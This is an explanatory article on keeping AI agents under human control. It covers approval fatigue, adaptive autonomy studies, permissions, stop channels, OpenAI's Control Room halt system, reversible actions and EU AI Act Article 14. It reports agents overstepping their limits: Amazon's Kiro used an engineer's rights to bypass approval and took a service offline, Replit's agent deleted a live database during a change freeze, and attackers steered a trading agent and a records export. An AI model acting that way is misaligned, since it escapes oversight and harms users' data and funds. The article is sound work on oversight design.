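Approving 97% of requests may be reasonable if nearly all of them are harmless. To test whether people would reject a dangerous one, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one request with a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% among testers who had already answered 50 or more requests.

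Each tester faced one dangerous command, so the result reflects people's response to a first failure. The sample is more than five times as large as the one in Bowden and colleagues' air traffic experiment. The conditions were artificial, since testers had none of their own files at risk. This may have made them careless, though knowing that someone was evaluating them may have had the opposite effect. Anthropic had an interest in the outcome, because it published the figures to explain why it was replacing approval requests with an automated check. That check became the default on its main individual and team plans in August 2026, so the earlier usage data come from a product that has since changed.

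If the 5% figure is roughly right, a consent step can lose most of its value within one session. People at that stage would approve 950 out of 1,000 dangerous commands, and removing the step would let through only 50 more. Consent would by then give people little more actual control than full autonomy, despite the large formal difference between the two. It may be better to ask for consent to plans, since users evidently think about them, though users probably rejected many plans because they disliked them, not because the plans were dangerous.

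An approval step can also fail because the agent never reaches it. In December 2025, Amazon's coding agent Kiro took on the access rights of the engineer who had assigned it a bug to fix. Changes to live systems normally required approval from two people, but the engineer's rights let Kiro bypass this rule. It deleted and rebuilt part of the system, and an Amazon cloud service in mainland China was offline for about 13 hours.

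### Whether the theory fits untrained users

Most theory about recovery predates the public's use of AI agents and may not carry over to it, according to *GenAI as complete cognitive automation for untrained users at population scale* (Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin, 2026). Researchers established the lumberjack effect and related findings with trained operators who had one well-defined job. Generative AI can perform all four stages of a task at once, from acquiring information to specifying an action, and untrained people use it for almost anything. Pak and colleagues consider it an open question whether the effects stay the same, grow stronger or change their nature under these conditions.

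Participants in the lumberjack experiments were "trained" only in a limited sense. Most were students, but even they had learned to do the task by hand before they received any automation. The Greek photographer had never written a program like the one he asked for. Return-to-manual performance isn't a meaningful measure for people who could never do the task manually, and a theory about losing skills doesn't apply to them.

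Complacency is more likely to carry over, because it seems to require only a run of good results. Yue came to trust her agent in this way over several weeks, and the testers' falling rejection rate fits the same pattern. The lack of time also carries over, because it depends on how fast the agent acts rather than on who is watching.

Untrained users should therefore be at the greatest disadvantage when a failure is silent and slow. Training would not have let Crane stop a nine-second deletion, but a programmer with time to read the photographer's command could have recognised it as a mistake. The laboratory study of coding agents is consistent with this, since advanced programmers resolved far more of the silent defects than beginners did.

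## Changing the level of autonomy during the work

Adaptive autonomy means changing an AI teammate's level of autonomy as the work goes on. It is meant to avoid two problems. Approval requests become much less useful when people answer too many of them, and full autonomy leaves people little time to prevent harm.

### Who changes the level, and on what signal

In the simplest arrangement, the person sets the AI's level of autonomy. A navigator might let the AI pilot fly alone over farmland but require approval for each turn near a town. *An Evaluation of Situational Autonomy for Human-AI Collaboration in a Shared Workspace* (Salikutluk, Schöpper and colleagues, 2024) cites a field study in which people could choose how much autonomy to give an agent that helped them switch electricity tariffs. Half chose a middle level, the rest stayed at the lowest, and nobody chose full autonomy. Users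 of Anthropic's coding agent, by contrast, turned off approvals more often as they gained experience.

The system can also change its own level of autonomy, or recommend a change and let the operator decide. *Adaptive Autonomy in the Air Force* (Paul, Durrmeyer and colleagues) describes a flight simulator with both options. In one mode, the AI recommends a takeover, which the operator may accept, and in another, an autopilot takes control according to preset criteria.

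An automatic change in the level of autonomy needs a signal to trigger it. Johnson (2025), in *Teaming With Technology*, distinguishes rules that respond to events, to the operator's state and to the operator's performance. An agent can also respond to its own confidence, meaning its estimate of how likely it is to be right.

| Signal | Example for the drone | How the rule could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
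| An event | The AI pilot needs approval for any turn towards forbidden airspace | The map leaves out part of the airspace |
| The operator's state | The AI pilot does more when the navigator's workload rises | The AI gains freedom when the navigator is least able to check it |
| The operator's performance | The AI pilot takes over after the navigator misses a target | The navigator was already correcting the mistake |
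| The AI's confidence | The AI pilot asks when it is unsure of the next target | The AI pilot is sure of the wrong target |

A primary reason for developing adaptive automation was to keep operators' workload manageable, so the machine usually does more when the person is busy. But the busy navigator in the workload example is also more likely to miss a silent failure. Giving the AI more autonomy at that moment relieves the navigator and also removes a check on the AI.

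### A benefit and a danger for the drone team

Suppose a flight has 40 turns, and only four head towards forbidden airspace. If the AI pilot needs consent for every turn, the navigator may approve 39 correct turns before the wrong one towards the dam. If it needs consent only for turns towards the airspace, the navigator answers four requests and has more reason to read each one. The falling rejection rate in Anthropic's approval test makes this benefit plausible, although the test didn't compare adaptive autonomy with constant consent.

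The AI may return control when the navigator is least ready for it. Suppose the AI pilot flies alone for 40 minutes, then meets gusts it can't handle and gives the controls to a navigator who has been on the radio. Someone who hasn't been following the flight is likely to need a long time to take over, so a handover shortly before a hazard could come too late. The gusts also make the drone harder to fly by hand.

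A team could reduce this danger by occasionally giving the navigator the controls in calm conditions. Johnson reports that systems designed to re-engage people periodically have helped them detect critical changes more reliably than constant high automation did.

### What people say they want

*Adapt and Overcome* (Hauptman, Schelble and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 103 people about how an AI teammate should adapt its autonomy, using ten short scenarios set in incident response, the work of dealing with events such as cyberattacks. The researchers then interviewed 22 of the participants and concluded that a team could set the AI's autonomy for each phase of work, based on how predictable the tasks are and how far formal procedures govern them. Salikutluk and colleagues summarise the participants' preference as more autonomy when risks are low and more human control when stakes are high.

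*Understanding the influence of AI autonomy on AI explainability levels* (Hauptman, Schelble and colleagues, 2024) reports a later experiment in which 44 people set up a simulated computer network. Each participant connected the cables while a hidden researcher, playing an AI, configured the devices. The AI asked half the participants for permission before every action, while for the rest it announced what it would do and went ahead. Everyone did two exercises, one with an AI that displayed and explained its commands, and one with an AI that only reported when it started and finished.

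The level of autonomy had no significant effect on trust, perceived competence, or how well participants felt they followed and understood the AI's actions. More explanation lowered trust (1.77 against 1.96 on a five-point scale, p = .04) and perceived competence (1.67 against 1.84, p = .02). These averages are puzzling because a score of 1 meant strong disagreement with positive statements about the agent, such as that it was trustworthy. Participants would therefore have rated both versions as untrustworthy and incompetent, even though the AI was scripted to do its job. If the scale ran the other way, more explanation would have raised trust.

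Twelve of the participants then joined design sessions about an AI that worked at nearly full autonomy, then dropped to partial autonomy when the team began to contain an incident. They wanted the AI to show its confidence, and one suggested that it could act alone when its confidence was above a set level and just report the outcome. They also wanted fuller written records as autonomy increased, so that they could reconstruct what had gone wrong. Such records could help people repair the effects of a failure, even if they came too late to prevent it.

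The series also includes twelve contextual inquiries, in which researchers questioned professionals from two kinds of team, in their usual work setting, about AI failures. The researchers concluded that the right time to change an AI's autonomy depends partly on how closely its role is tied to its teammates' roles. On the drone team, changing who steers immediately affects the photographer, whereas an AI that files the pictures after landing could change its level of autonomy without disturbing anyone.

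All this evidence concerns preferences and perceptions. People may know a good deal about which tasks they can safely hand over, but the study of silent defects in AI-written code showed that their confidence doesn't reliably predict what they will catch. The 2024 experiment also kept autonomy the same for each participant and inserted no AI failure, so it didn't test whether changing the level helps people recover. *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 133 empirical papers on teams of people and agents and found that researchers often neglect adaptability.

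### An agent that adjusted its own autonomy

Salikutluk and colleagues compared fixed and adaptive autonomy. They assigned ten people to each of five conditions, and each person played three eight-minute rounds of a computer game set in an office. The person and a simulated robot unpacked deliveries, filed documents and shelved books. Only the person could pick up the documents and only the robot could pick up their labels, so neither could do the whole job alone. A team earned five points for each completed folder or shelved book and one for each piece of rubbish it threw away.

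| Agent | What it did when a change of action seemed useful | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| No autonomy | Waited for a command or carried on | 206.0 |
| Low autonomy | Asked the person what to do | 197.4 |
| Moderate autonomy | Suggested an action and waited for approval | 203.3 |
| High autonomy | Changed its own action and told the person | 210.9 |
| Adaptive autonomy | Switched among these levels by rule | 220.0 |

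The rules took account of the agent's confidence, the consequences of failure and what the person seemed to be doing. For example, when the person needed a label, the adaptive agent asked what to do if it had low confidence, proposed a colour if it had medium confidence, and brought the label without asking if it had high confidence. It also accepted a delivery by itself when the person was too far from the door or seemed not to have noticed the bell.

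Teams with the adaptive agent had the highest average score, but none of the score differences were significant. Their lead over the high-autonomy teams was about 9 points, or a quarter of the standard deviation within each group. With ten people per group, a lead of that size could easily be due to chance.

Teams with the adaptive or high-autonomy agent accepted significantly more deliveries than the other teams. Since the high-autonomy agent had the same advantage without adapting, the likely reason is that both agents could answer the door without asking.

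The researchers deliberately made the agent misjudge some label colours, but these failures were minor. When the high-autonomy agent brought the wrong label, most participants either gave it a new command or found a document that matched the label. Only three participants threw away wrong labels, ten in total. The mistakes were visible and caused little delay, and participants could overrule the agent at any point.

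A missed delivery was the only serious failure possible in the game. Salikutluk and colleagues suggest that adaptive autonomy might help more in settings with more ways to fail, but their experiment can't show that. They also didn't report what share of the agent's mistakes people corrected in each condition.

### Pooled evidence on failures

Johnson's meta-analysis offers more direct but still weak support. It combined 35 studies published between 2000 and 2025 that compared adaptive automation with fixed automation or manual work. Johnson expressed the differences as Hedges' g, which is similar to Cohen's d but corrects for small samples.

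| Outcome | Average benefit of adaptive automation (g) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Task performance | 0.35 | 0.10 to 0.60 |
| Safety and failure management | 0.30 | 0.05 to 0.55 |
| Lower workload | 0.50 | 0.25 to 0.75 |

If scores follow a bell curve, a g of 0.30 means that the average person with adaptive automation manages failures better than 62% of people without it. At the ends of the confidence interval, that figure would be 52% or 71%, so the benefit could be anywhere from almost nothing to useful.

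Johnson does not report how many of the 35 studies contributed to the failure result, but says that direct safety measures were rare. The failure category combines recovery from failed automation, detection of critical events, and measures of situation awareness, so a study could contribute to the average without ever making the automation fail.

Mixing the comparison groups is also a problem, since people with adaptive automation might do better than people working by hand because automation helps, whether or not it adapts. To show that adaptation itself helps, researchers need to compare adaptive automation with fixed automation that is otherwise the same.

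Readers can't easily check the calculation either. Johnson doesn't list the 35 studies or report how much their results varied, and the reference list omits some studies the text cites. The three confidence intervals each extend exactly 0.25 on either side of the average, which would be a surprising coincidence if different studies measured each outcome. Johnson marks all these figures as approximate.

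Only two of the studies in the meta-analysis tested how well people did the task by hand afterwards. One found no significant difference between adaptive and fixed support, and the other suggested a slight decline after adaptive support. So the meta-analysis provides almost no evidence that adaptive autonomy protects people's performance when they return to manual work.

### Lowering autonomy after overstepping

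An AI could also reduce its own autonomy after it has exceeded its authority. *Put Words into Action* (Kroon, 2025), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, tested whether this would restore people's trust. Thirty participants each led two robots through a simulated search-and-rescue mission. One robot explored by itself, while the other followed the participant's orders. About four minutes into the mission, the exploring robot ordered the other one to help it, without first asking the participant.

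The robot then promised to do better. For half of the participants, it also began to recommend actions instead of announcing them, and a new button let these participants forbid it from working with the other robot.

| | Before overstepping | Just after | End of mission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean trust, promise only | 66.3 | 60.2 | 58.8 |
| Mean trust, promise and lower autonomy | 63.8 | 61.7 | 55.1 |

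Trust kept falling in both groups. It fell further when the robot lowered its autonomy, but the difference in trust recovery wasn't significant (p = .15). Kroon suggests the button may have reminded people of what the robot had done and given them one more thing to manage. The simulation also slowed badly as the mission went on, which may have lowered trust in both groups.

Lower trust isn't necessarily bad for recovery, since people who trust an agent less may check it more. Nine of the 15 participants with the button used it to forbid cooperation, and the button-press counts imply that five of them had allowed it again by the end. This suggests that some people wanted the control the button gave them, even though it didn't restore their trust.

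At least one participant in the promise-only group didn't seem to recognise that the robot had overstepped, writing that the robots had acted "100% on my decisions". An apology and a lower level of autonomy can't repair much if the person doesn't know what happened. This remedy also depends on the AI detecting its own mistake, and the AI pilot flying to the dam has not detected its mistake.

### Confusion about who is in charge

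Each time the level changes, the person and the AI may disagree about who should act next. If the AI pilot requests approval and the navigator misses the message, each may wait for the other. Salikutluk and colleagues found that people reacted to only 27% of the low-autonomy agent's 2,181 messages. Some said they often missed messages because they were concentrating on their own tasks.

A robot that was waiting for orders could make its leader feel less in control. Kroon's participants sometimes complained that a robot had gone silent. Judging by the logs, in some of these cases the robot seems to have been waiting for an answer to a message the participant had overlooked. One participant felt that control "could be taken from me at any time" because the robot might stop asking questions.

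The opposite mistake is to believe that the AI still needs approval when it doesn't, as happened to Summer Yue when the software dropped her instruction to wait. Johnson warns that people may also fail to take over because they expect the automation to adapt and handle the problem. Johnson recommends always showing the current level of autonomy and, preferably, the reason for each change. That would help a navigator who looks at the display, but a navigator on the radio could still miss the change. Nols, Ulfert and Gevers argue in *Old Theories, New Teams* that teams of people and autonomous agents often struggle to adapt and that theories of human teams don't fully account for these teams.

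### The cost of switching

Even when a person notices that the level of autonomy has changed, it takes attention to work out what the AI will now do and which tasks have become theirs. Salikutluk and colleagues used four levels instead of the traditional ten partly because people might find it hard to keep adjusting their expectations.

How much a change in autonomy burdens the operator depends on what triggers it. Johnson cites experiments by Sauer and colleagues in which automation that responded to the operator's performance sometimes led to more workload, fatigue and anxiety than automation that responded to events or let operators choose the level. An operator may worry that they will lose control after any small error. Under high stress, letting operators choose the level led to more active strategies and greater self-confidence, but an overloaded operator may not have time to choose.

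Frequent switching can also look like a malfunction. Suppose the AI pilot needs consent whenever its confidence is below 80%. If its confidence moves back and forth between 79% and 81%, the navigator will keep gaining and losing the right to approve turns. The designers could prevent most of this switching by requiring consent below 70% and restoring full autonomy only above 90%. However, if the AI pilot's confidence then fell from above 90% to 75%, it would keep acting alone.

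### When the rule itself fails

An adaptation rule can misjudge the person as well as the AI. The agent in the office game treated the person as having seen everything in their estimated field of view, although the researchers acknowledged that people don't notice everything in front of them. A similar rule on the drone team might leave the navigator to handle a warning because they are facing the map, even if they are thinking about the radio call.

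A more serious weakness of rules based on the AI's confidence is that they don't help when the AI is wrong but certain. They can help when the AI pilot can't tell whether the next target is the bridge or the dam, but not when it is certain the target is the dam and the target is really the bridge. That is also when the navigator has the fewest signs that anything is wrong.

A simple model with invented numbers shows how much this could matter. Suppose people recover from 70% of failures when the AI needs consent and from 30% when it acts alone. If an adaptation rule requires consent in time for a share *s* of the failures, people recover from this percentage overall:

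70*s* + 30(1 − *s*) = 30 + 40*s*

A rule that works for 80% of failures raises recovery from 30% to 62%. But people may come to rely on the rule and check less whenever the AI acts alone. If they then recover from only 10% of the failures that the rule misses, the percentage becomes:

70*s* + 10(1 − *s*) = 10 + 60*s*

The adaptive system now does better than constant full autonomy only if the rule works for more than a third of failures. If it works for 20%, people recover from 22% of failures, compared with 30% under constant full autonomy.

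Designers can make the rule less likely to fail along with the AI by basing it on separate information. For example, a rule requiring consent for any turn towards forbidden airspace would stop the AI pilot's turn to the dam no matter how confident the AI was, because the rule depends on the airspace map, not the AI's choice of target. The navigator would still have to notice that the drone was heading for the wrong place.

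## Controls, training and legal duties that keep intervention possible

A rule that makes the AI pilot ask before turning towards forbidden airspace gives the navigator a chance to recover. The navigator still has to see that the target is wrong, stop the turn, and undo anything the drone has already done. Each step needs its own support, because the navigator needs both a clear display to notice the failure and a stop button to act on it.

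*A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) sorts 361 design requirements from 14 sources, including NASA and aviation standards. It puts status displays and control of the robot in separate categories, because a display keeps people informed without changing what the robot does. Human override is in a third category, as a fixed part of the design. A design team could therefore build every required display and still give operators no way to intervene.

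### Displays for noticing and understanding

Wang and colleagues describe users who couldn't tell what an agent had done, was doing or planned to do. One user asked an agent to tidy a desktop and couldn't see which files it was removing until a folder with about 15 years of family photos had disappeared. In another case, an attacker gave a trading agent instructions to move funds, and nobody saw them in the queue before about $106,200 was gone. A list of current actions might have helped the first user save the photos, but only a list of pending actions could have let someone stop the transfer in time.

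A display can also show the right information in a form that operators can't use in time. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) examines a hypothetical air traffic system that recommends a new landing order when an aircraft needs to land unexpectedly. The recommended order might keep changing, or the controller might need too long to understand it. If this happens often enough, controllers may ignore the system or follow it without understanding it. This is a design analysis that nobody tested on controllers.

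The experimental evidence on displays is mixed. In Bowden and colleagues' air traffic experiment, people missed fewer failures when highlighting kept marking the conflict. In Kaufman and colleagues' study, poor explanations made programmers more confident and less accurate. The highlighting showed people a fact about the traffic, while the explanations gave them more AI output to judge. For the drone, this favours a map marking the bridge from the team's original list over a paragraph from the AI pilot justifying its route.

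### Training with failures

People can also experience automation failures in training, before a failure can do any harm. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) tested this with 24 engineering students and a version of the simulated space capsule. When something broke, an automated aid raised an alarm, named the fault and listed the repair steps.

The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail. Half then practised on ten faults that the aid handled correctly. The other half also practised on ten faults, but the aid gave no alarm for two of them, and an experimenter told these students which faults they had detected. In the test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly before it missed one.

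| | Warned only | Warned and trained with missed alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute when the aid reported no fault | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Students who missed the first silent fault | 80% | 18.2% |
| Students who missed the second silent fault | 22.2% | 18.2% |

The groups were very small. The percentages for noticing the first silent fault match 8 of 10 students in one group and 2 of 11 in the warned-only group, which suggests that two warned-only students are missing from the count. Even if both had noticed the fault, the difference would still be significant (p = .03 in the same one-tailed test).

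By the second silent fault, the groups no longer differed, probably because the warned-only students had now experienced a failure too. The training seems to have let people experience their first failure where it did no damage. This could be most of the benefit anyone needs with an AI teammate that rarely fails, because the first real failure may be the one that destroys something.

But the benefit didn't extend to other kinds of failure. When the aid gave a false diagnosis for the last fault, 74% of the students followed it, and practice with missed alarms made no difference. Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hüper that trained people with false diagnoses instead. Those trainees checked later diagnoses more thoroughly but, in an exploratory analysis, did no extra checking while the aid reported no faults.

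A navigator who has practised with an AI pilot that fails to warn of low fuel might therefore still follow the pilot to the wrong target. Bahner and colleagues recommend that training cover every function of the automation and the ways each can fail. This is feasible for a drone with a handful of functions, but not for a general-purpose agent, because nobody can list everything it does and every way it can fail.

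The experiment also can't show how long the effect lasts, because the students trained and were tested in the same four-hour session. The effect lasted through nine correct alarms, but an operator may see thousands between failures.

Other reviews disagree about training in general. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias, the tendency to follow an aid's wrong advice or overlook what it fails to report. *Check the box!* describes a flight simulation in which people who were taught about automation bias and encouraged to verify the system did better than a control group. The two reviews can both be right if training reduces these errors without eliminating them, as Bahner and colleagues found for missed alarms.

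### Limits in prompts and limits in permissions

A user can limit an agent by writing "do not delete anything" in its instructions or by giving it an account that can't delete files. Wang and colleagues describe the written instruction as a request that the agent weighs against others. The language model receives the prohibition as text, along with the task, file contents and any error messages, and generates its next action from all of these. The model may misjudge which instruction applies, or the software may drop the prohibition, as happened to Summer Yue's prohibition. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a company founder's live database during an explicit freeze on changes.

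A permission differs from a written rule because a separate program enforces it. When the agent tries to delete a file, the operating system checks whether the agent's account may do so and refuses if it may not, regardless of the agent's reasoning. An agent that follows a written rule 99.9% of the time will break it about ten times in 10,000 actions to which the rule applies, while a correctly set permission will block all ten violations.

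Permissions tend to fail because they are set incorrectly, as they were at PocketOS and with Amazon's Kiro. Giving an agent a person's own account is usually a bad choice, since that account carries access for work the agent will never do. A separate account with only the rights the task needs is safer, though someone has to work out what those rights are.

Permissions can't enforce every limit. Software can stop an agent from sending email, but it can't easily distinguish a helpful email from a misleading one, so users still need to give the agent written instructions for matters of judgement. There is little reason to rely on written instructions for an action as well defined as deleting a database, which permissions can block.

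### A separate channel for stopping

A stop command typed into the chat has the same weakness as a limit typed into the prompt, and it may also not take effect until the agent finishes what it is doing. A stop channel should instead cut off something the agent needs to continue, such as the running program, its account or its network connection. It should also work wherever the supervisor is likely to be, unlike Yue's, which worked only at her computer.

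Actions an agent has started can continue after the agent is stopped. Wang and colleagues describe an Australian telecommunications company whose bot kept sending technicians to jobs by mistake while staff tried to halt it. Each failed attempt left more technicians on the road, and switching off the bot would not have recalled them.

Stopping a physical machine abruptly can cause harm, so a drone that loses its AI pilot in mid-air has to hover or land. Mavridou and colleagues give the example of a failed robot that enters a safe mode, alerts the human, or does both. Designers have to choose the safe state beforehand, because a supervisor with four seconds to act can't work one out.

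### OpenAI's central halt system

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a system for stopping research jobs across the entire company. The system tracks jobs that train models, evaluate them or use them to process data, and it halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause a job.

A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署"Control Room"控制系统* (2026), describes how the system stops a training job. Monitoring models check the reasoning and actions of the model in training, and can raise an alert or pause the job themselves. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends the job's identification number to Control Room. The next time the job requests output from the model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission and refuses the request if it doesn't. The delay of up to 35 seconds occurs because the software temporarily stores the results of earlier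 permission checks in a cache. OpenAI is trying to eliminate the delay.

None of this requires the model's cooperation. If Control Room breaks down, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the software rejects every request until the service returns, which engineers call failing closed. A stop button that has to send a signal fails open instead. If its wire breaks, the machine keeps running, and nobody discovers the fault until they press the button.

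OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, sets out the company's wider safeguards for research, internal use and public release. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), training takes place without an internet connection, and the work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. Stopping the work after that particular failure therefore doesn't depend on a human operator noticing or understanding it.

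For other failures, the 35 seconds begin only once a person or a monitor has decided to act:

time to notice + time to decide + up to 35 seconds < time until the harm

The agent at PocketOS deleted the database in nine seconds. If someone had ordered a halt the moment the deletion began, a system like this could have taken effect 26 seconds after the deletion finished, though it would still have prevented a second one. Blocking a model's output also doesn't cancel a command that another computer is already carrying out.

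The 35-second figure measures how fast the stop is, not how often the monitors catch a problem. It applies to research jobs; OpenAI has separate arrangements for taking models offline in its public services.

### Why approval requests become routine

An approval request can stop an action before it does any harm, but only if people read the request. Wang and colleagues list four ways this control fails: the agent can skip it, it can be missing for the one action that matters, the agent can inherit the approver's rights, or people can fall into the habit of approving everything. In one case where the approval step was missing, a financial firm's agent exported 45,000 customer records after someone presented the export as routine administration.

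Users approve requests routinely when nearly all of them are harmless, so one remedy is to ask less often. An agent that takes 200 actions in a session, five of them irreversible, could ask about only those five. If users then stayed as alert as Anthropic's testers were early in a session, they would reject about 17 of every 100 dangerous commands, instead of the 5 that testers rejected after 50 or more requests. The other 83 would still get through. On these numbers, approval is worth adding to permissions and backups but can't replace them.

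Larwood and colleagues suggest monitoring operators for unusual patterns in the decisions they accept. A reviewer who approves 300 requests in a row at two seconds each is probably not reading them. But a high approval rate could also mean the requests were fine, so an employer would learn more by occasionally inserting a fake dangerous request, as Anthropic did, and seeing whether anyone rejects it.

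### Actions that people can undo

Repair depends on decisions made before the failure. Wang and colleagues argue that designers can't add an undo function afterwards, because undoing an action relies on what the action left intact. They therefore treat reversibility as a property of the actions the agent is allowed to take.

With staged execution, the agent prepares its changes without making them final. It might work on a copy of a database, which replaces the original only after a person or an automated test has checked it. Or its deletions might take effect only after a delay, such as the 48 hours that Railway now applies. A reversible action takes effect at once but preserves what is needed to undo it. For example, the agent can move a file to a holding folder instead of erasing it. Backups cover the remaining cases, provided the agent's account can't reach them, as it could at PocketOS.

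These measures help most with silent failures, because they extend the deadline:

time to notice + time to understand + time to restore < time until the last good copy expires

The slower people are to notice a type of failure, the longer copies have to be kept. If a holding folder keeps files for 30 days, a user who notices a failure on day 45 needs an older backup. Keeping copies longer takes more storage and can conflict with a duty to erase personal data.

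Other actions cannot be staged. An agent can hold an email for ten minutes before sending it, but nobody can unsend it after that. The case for reversibility rests mainly on incidents and on how computers store data, because participants in recovery experiments have rarely had anything to restore.

### An agent that deletes files

Suppose someone asks an agent to free up space on a shared drive and adds, "Don't touch the family photos." Most of the photos are in a folder called Photos, but 6,000 exist only in a folder called export_2, which the agent mistakes for leftover program files. The agent deletes 100 files per second, so clearing the folder takes a minute. The user notices after 20 seconds, when 2,000 photos have already been deleted.

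| | Without the controls | With the controls |
|---|---|---|
| Display | "Cleaning up…" | Lists each folder, with the number and type of files |
| Limit | The sentence about photos | The agent's account can't change Photos or the backup, or erase anything |
| Stop | A chat message, which the agent reads once the folder is empty | A button that suspends the agent's account within 5 seconds |
| What happens to export_2 | The agent erases all 6,000 photos | The agent moves 2,500 photos to a holding folder before it stops |
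| Repair | The backup was on the same drive, and the agent erased it as a duplicate | The user moves the 2,500 photos back |

The ban on erasing protected these pictures because it doesn't depend on anyone knowing where the photos are. The limit on the Photos folder didn't protect them, because the user had forgotten that some were elsewhere. If the user had been away making coffee, the agent would have moved all 6,000, but they would still have been in the holding folder that evening.

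The user could lose the photos even with every control in place. If the holding folder empties after 30 days, the backup keeps only the last 60 days, and nobody opens export_2 until the following summer, both copies will be gone.

### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act makes several of these measures a legal duty for high-risk systems, which include AI for recruitment, credit scoring and some uses in policing and critical infrastructure. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, with oversight measures that suit the system's risks, level of autonomy and context.

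As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who oversee the system must be able to:

- understand its capabilities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

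Article 14's list covers all four parts of recovery, but its coverage of repair is limited. Reversing an output, such as the rejection of a job application, is easier than reversing what an agent has done to someone else's data. A tool for tidying files or writing ordinary code would probably not count as high-risk, so Article 14 would not have covered most of the agents that deleted people's data.

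The evidence for the items on the list is uneven. Awareness of automation bias is the weakest item if a provider only gives a warning, because 80% of the students who were only warned in Bahner and colleagues' study missed the first silent fault. Practice with failures would meet the requirement better. Article 14 also generally requires two people to separately verify certain remote biometric identifications, such as face recognition in a crowd, before anyone acts on them. *Check the box!* reports that crews in a flight simulation were as prone to automation bias as individuals. But those crews decided together, and separate checks may work better if the second person doesn't see the first person's answer.

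As adopted in 2024, the Act was to apply Article 14 to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, and to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. Whether a provider already has to comply depends on whether that postponement is in force. The EU gained powers in August 2026 to inspect AI models and fine their providers, according to a news article republished by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, but those powers are separate from Article 14.

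OpenAI's Control Room stops research jobs inside the company, mostly before any customer uses the model, while Article 14 covers finished systems already in use. OpenAI gives a time limit for stopping a job. Article 14 gives none but requires the system to stop in a safe state. A US bill that Lieu supports is closer to OpenAI's approach. It would require AI companies to keep the ability to shut down, throttle or suspend their models.

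### Responsibility for failures that nobody could catch

Critics worry that such duties create someone to blame. The navigator who needs eleven seconds to check a target can't use a ten-second veto to prevent a wrong turn, but the records will show that a qualified person was overseeing the drone and did not object. Madeleine Clare Elish has called this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash, because the human operator absorbs the blame and protects the reputation of the system and its makers.

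The experiments support this objection. In Manzey and colleagues' study, most of the students who accepted a wrong diagnosis had opened every reading they needed to reject it. An investigator reading the log would see that a student had checked all the necessary readings and still decided wrongly, and would probably conclude that the student had been careless.

Defenders of Article 14 can reply that it places the main duty on the provider, who must make effective oversight possible. A separate article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If the navigator never had enough time, the provider has arguably broken the law, rather than the navigator. Wang and colleagues similarly assign part of the responsibility to whoever configured the system when a failure depends on what a person could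 see, stop or undo.

Holding people responsible can also improve their checking. *Check the box!* cites flight simulations in which making people responsible for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions reduced automation bias. This supports holding people responsible for failures they could have caught with more care, but it does not help the navigator, who would need a longer countdown.

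Whether the objection holds depends on how regulators judge "effective". If a named overseer and a stop button are enough, the critics are right, because a company can supply both without anyone being able to catch a failure. A stricter regulator could require the provider to insert a realistic fault, without warning, while typical overseers are at work, and report how many noticed it and stopped it in time. If only 12 of 60 did, the provider could not cite the overseer as the safeguard and would have to give overseers more time, limit what the system may do or make its actions reversible.
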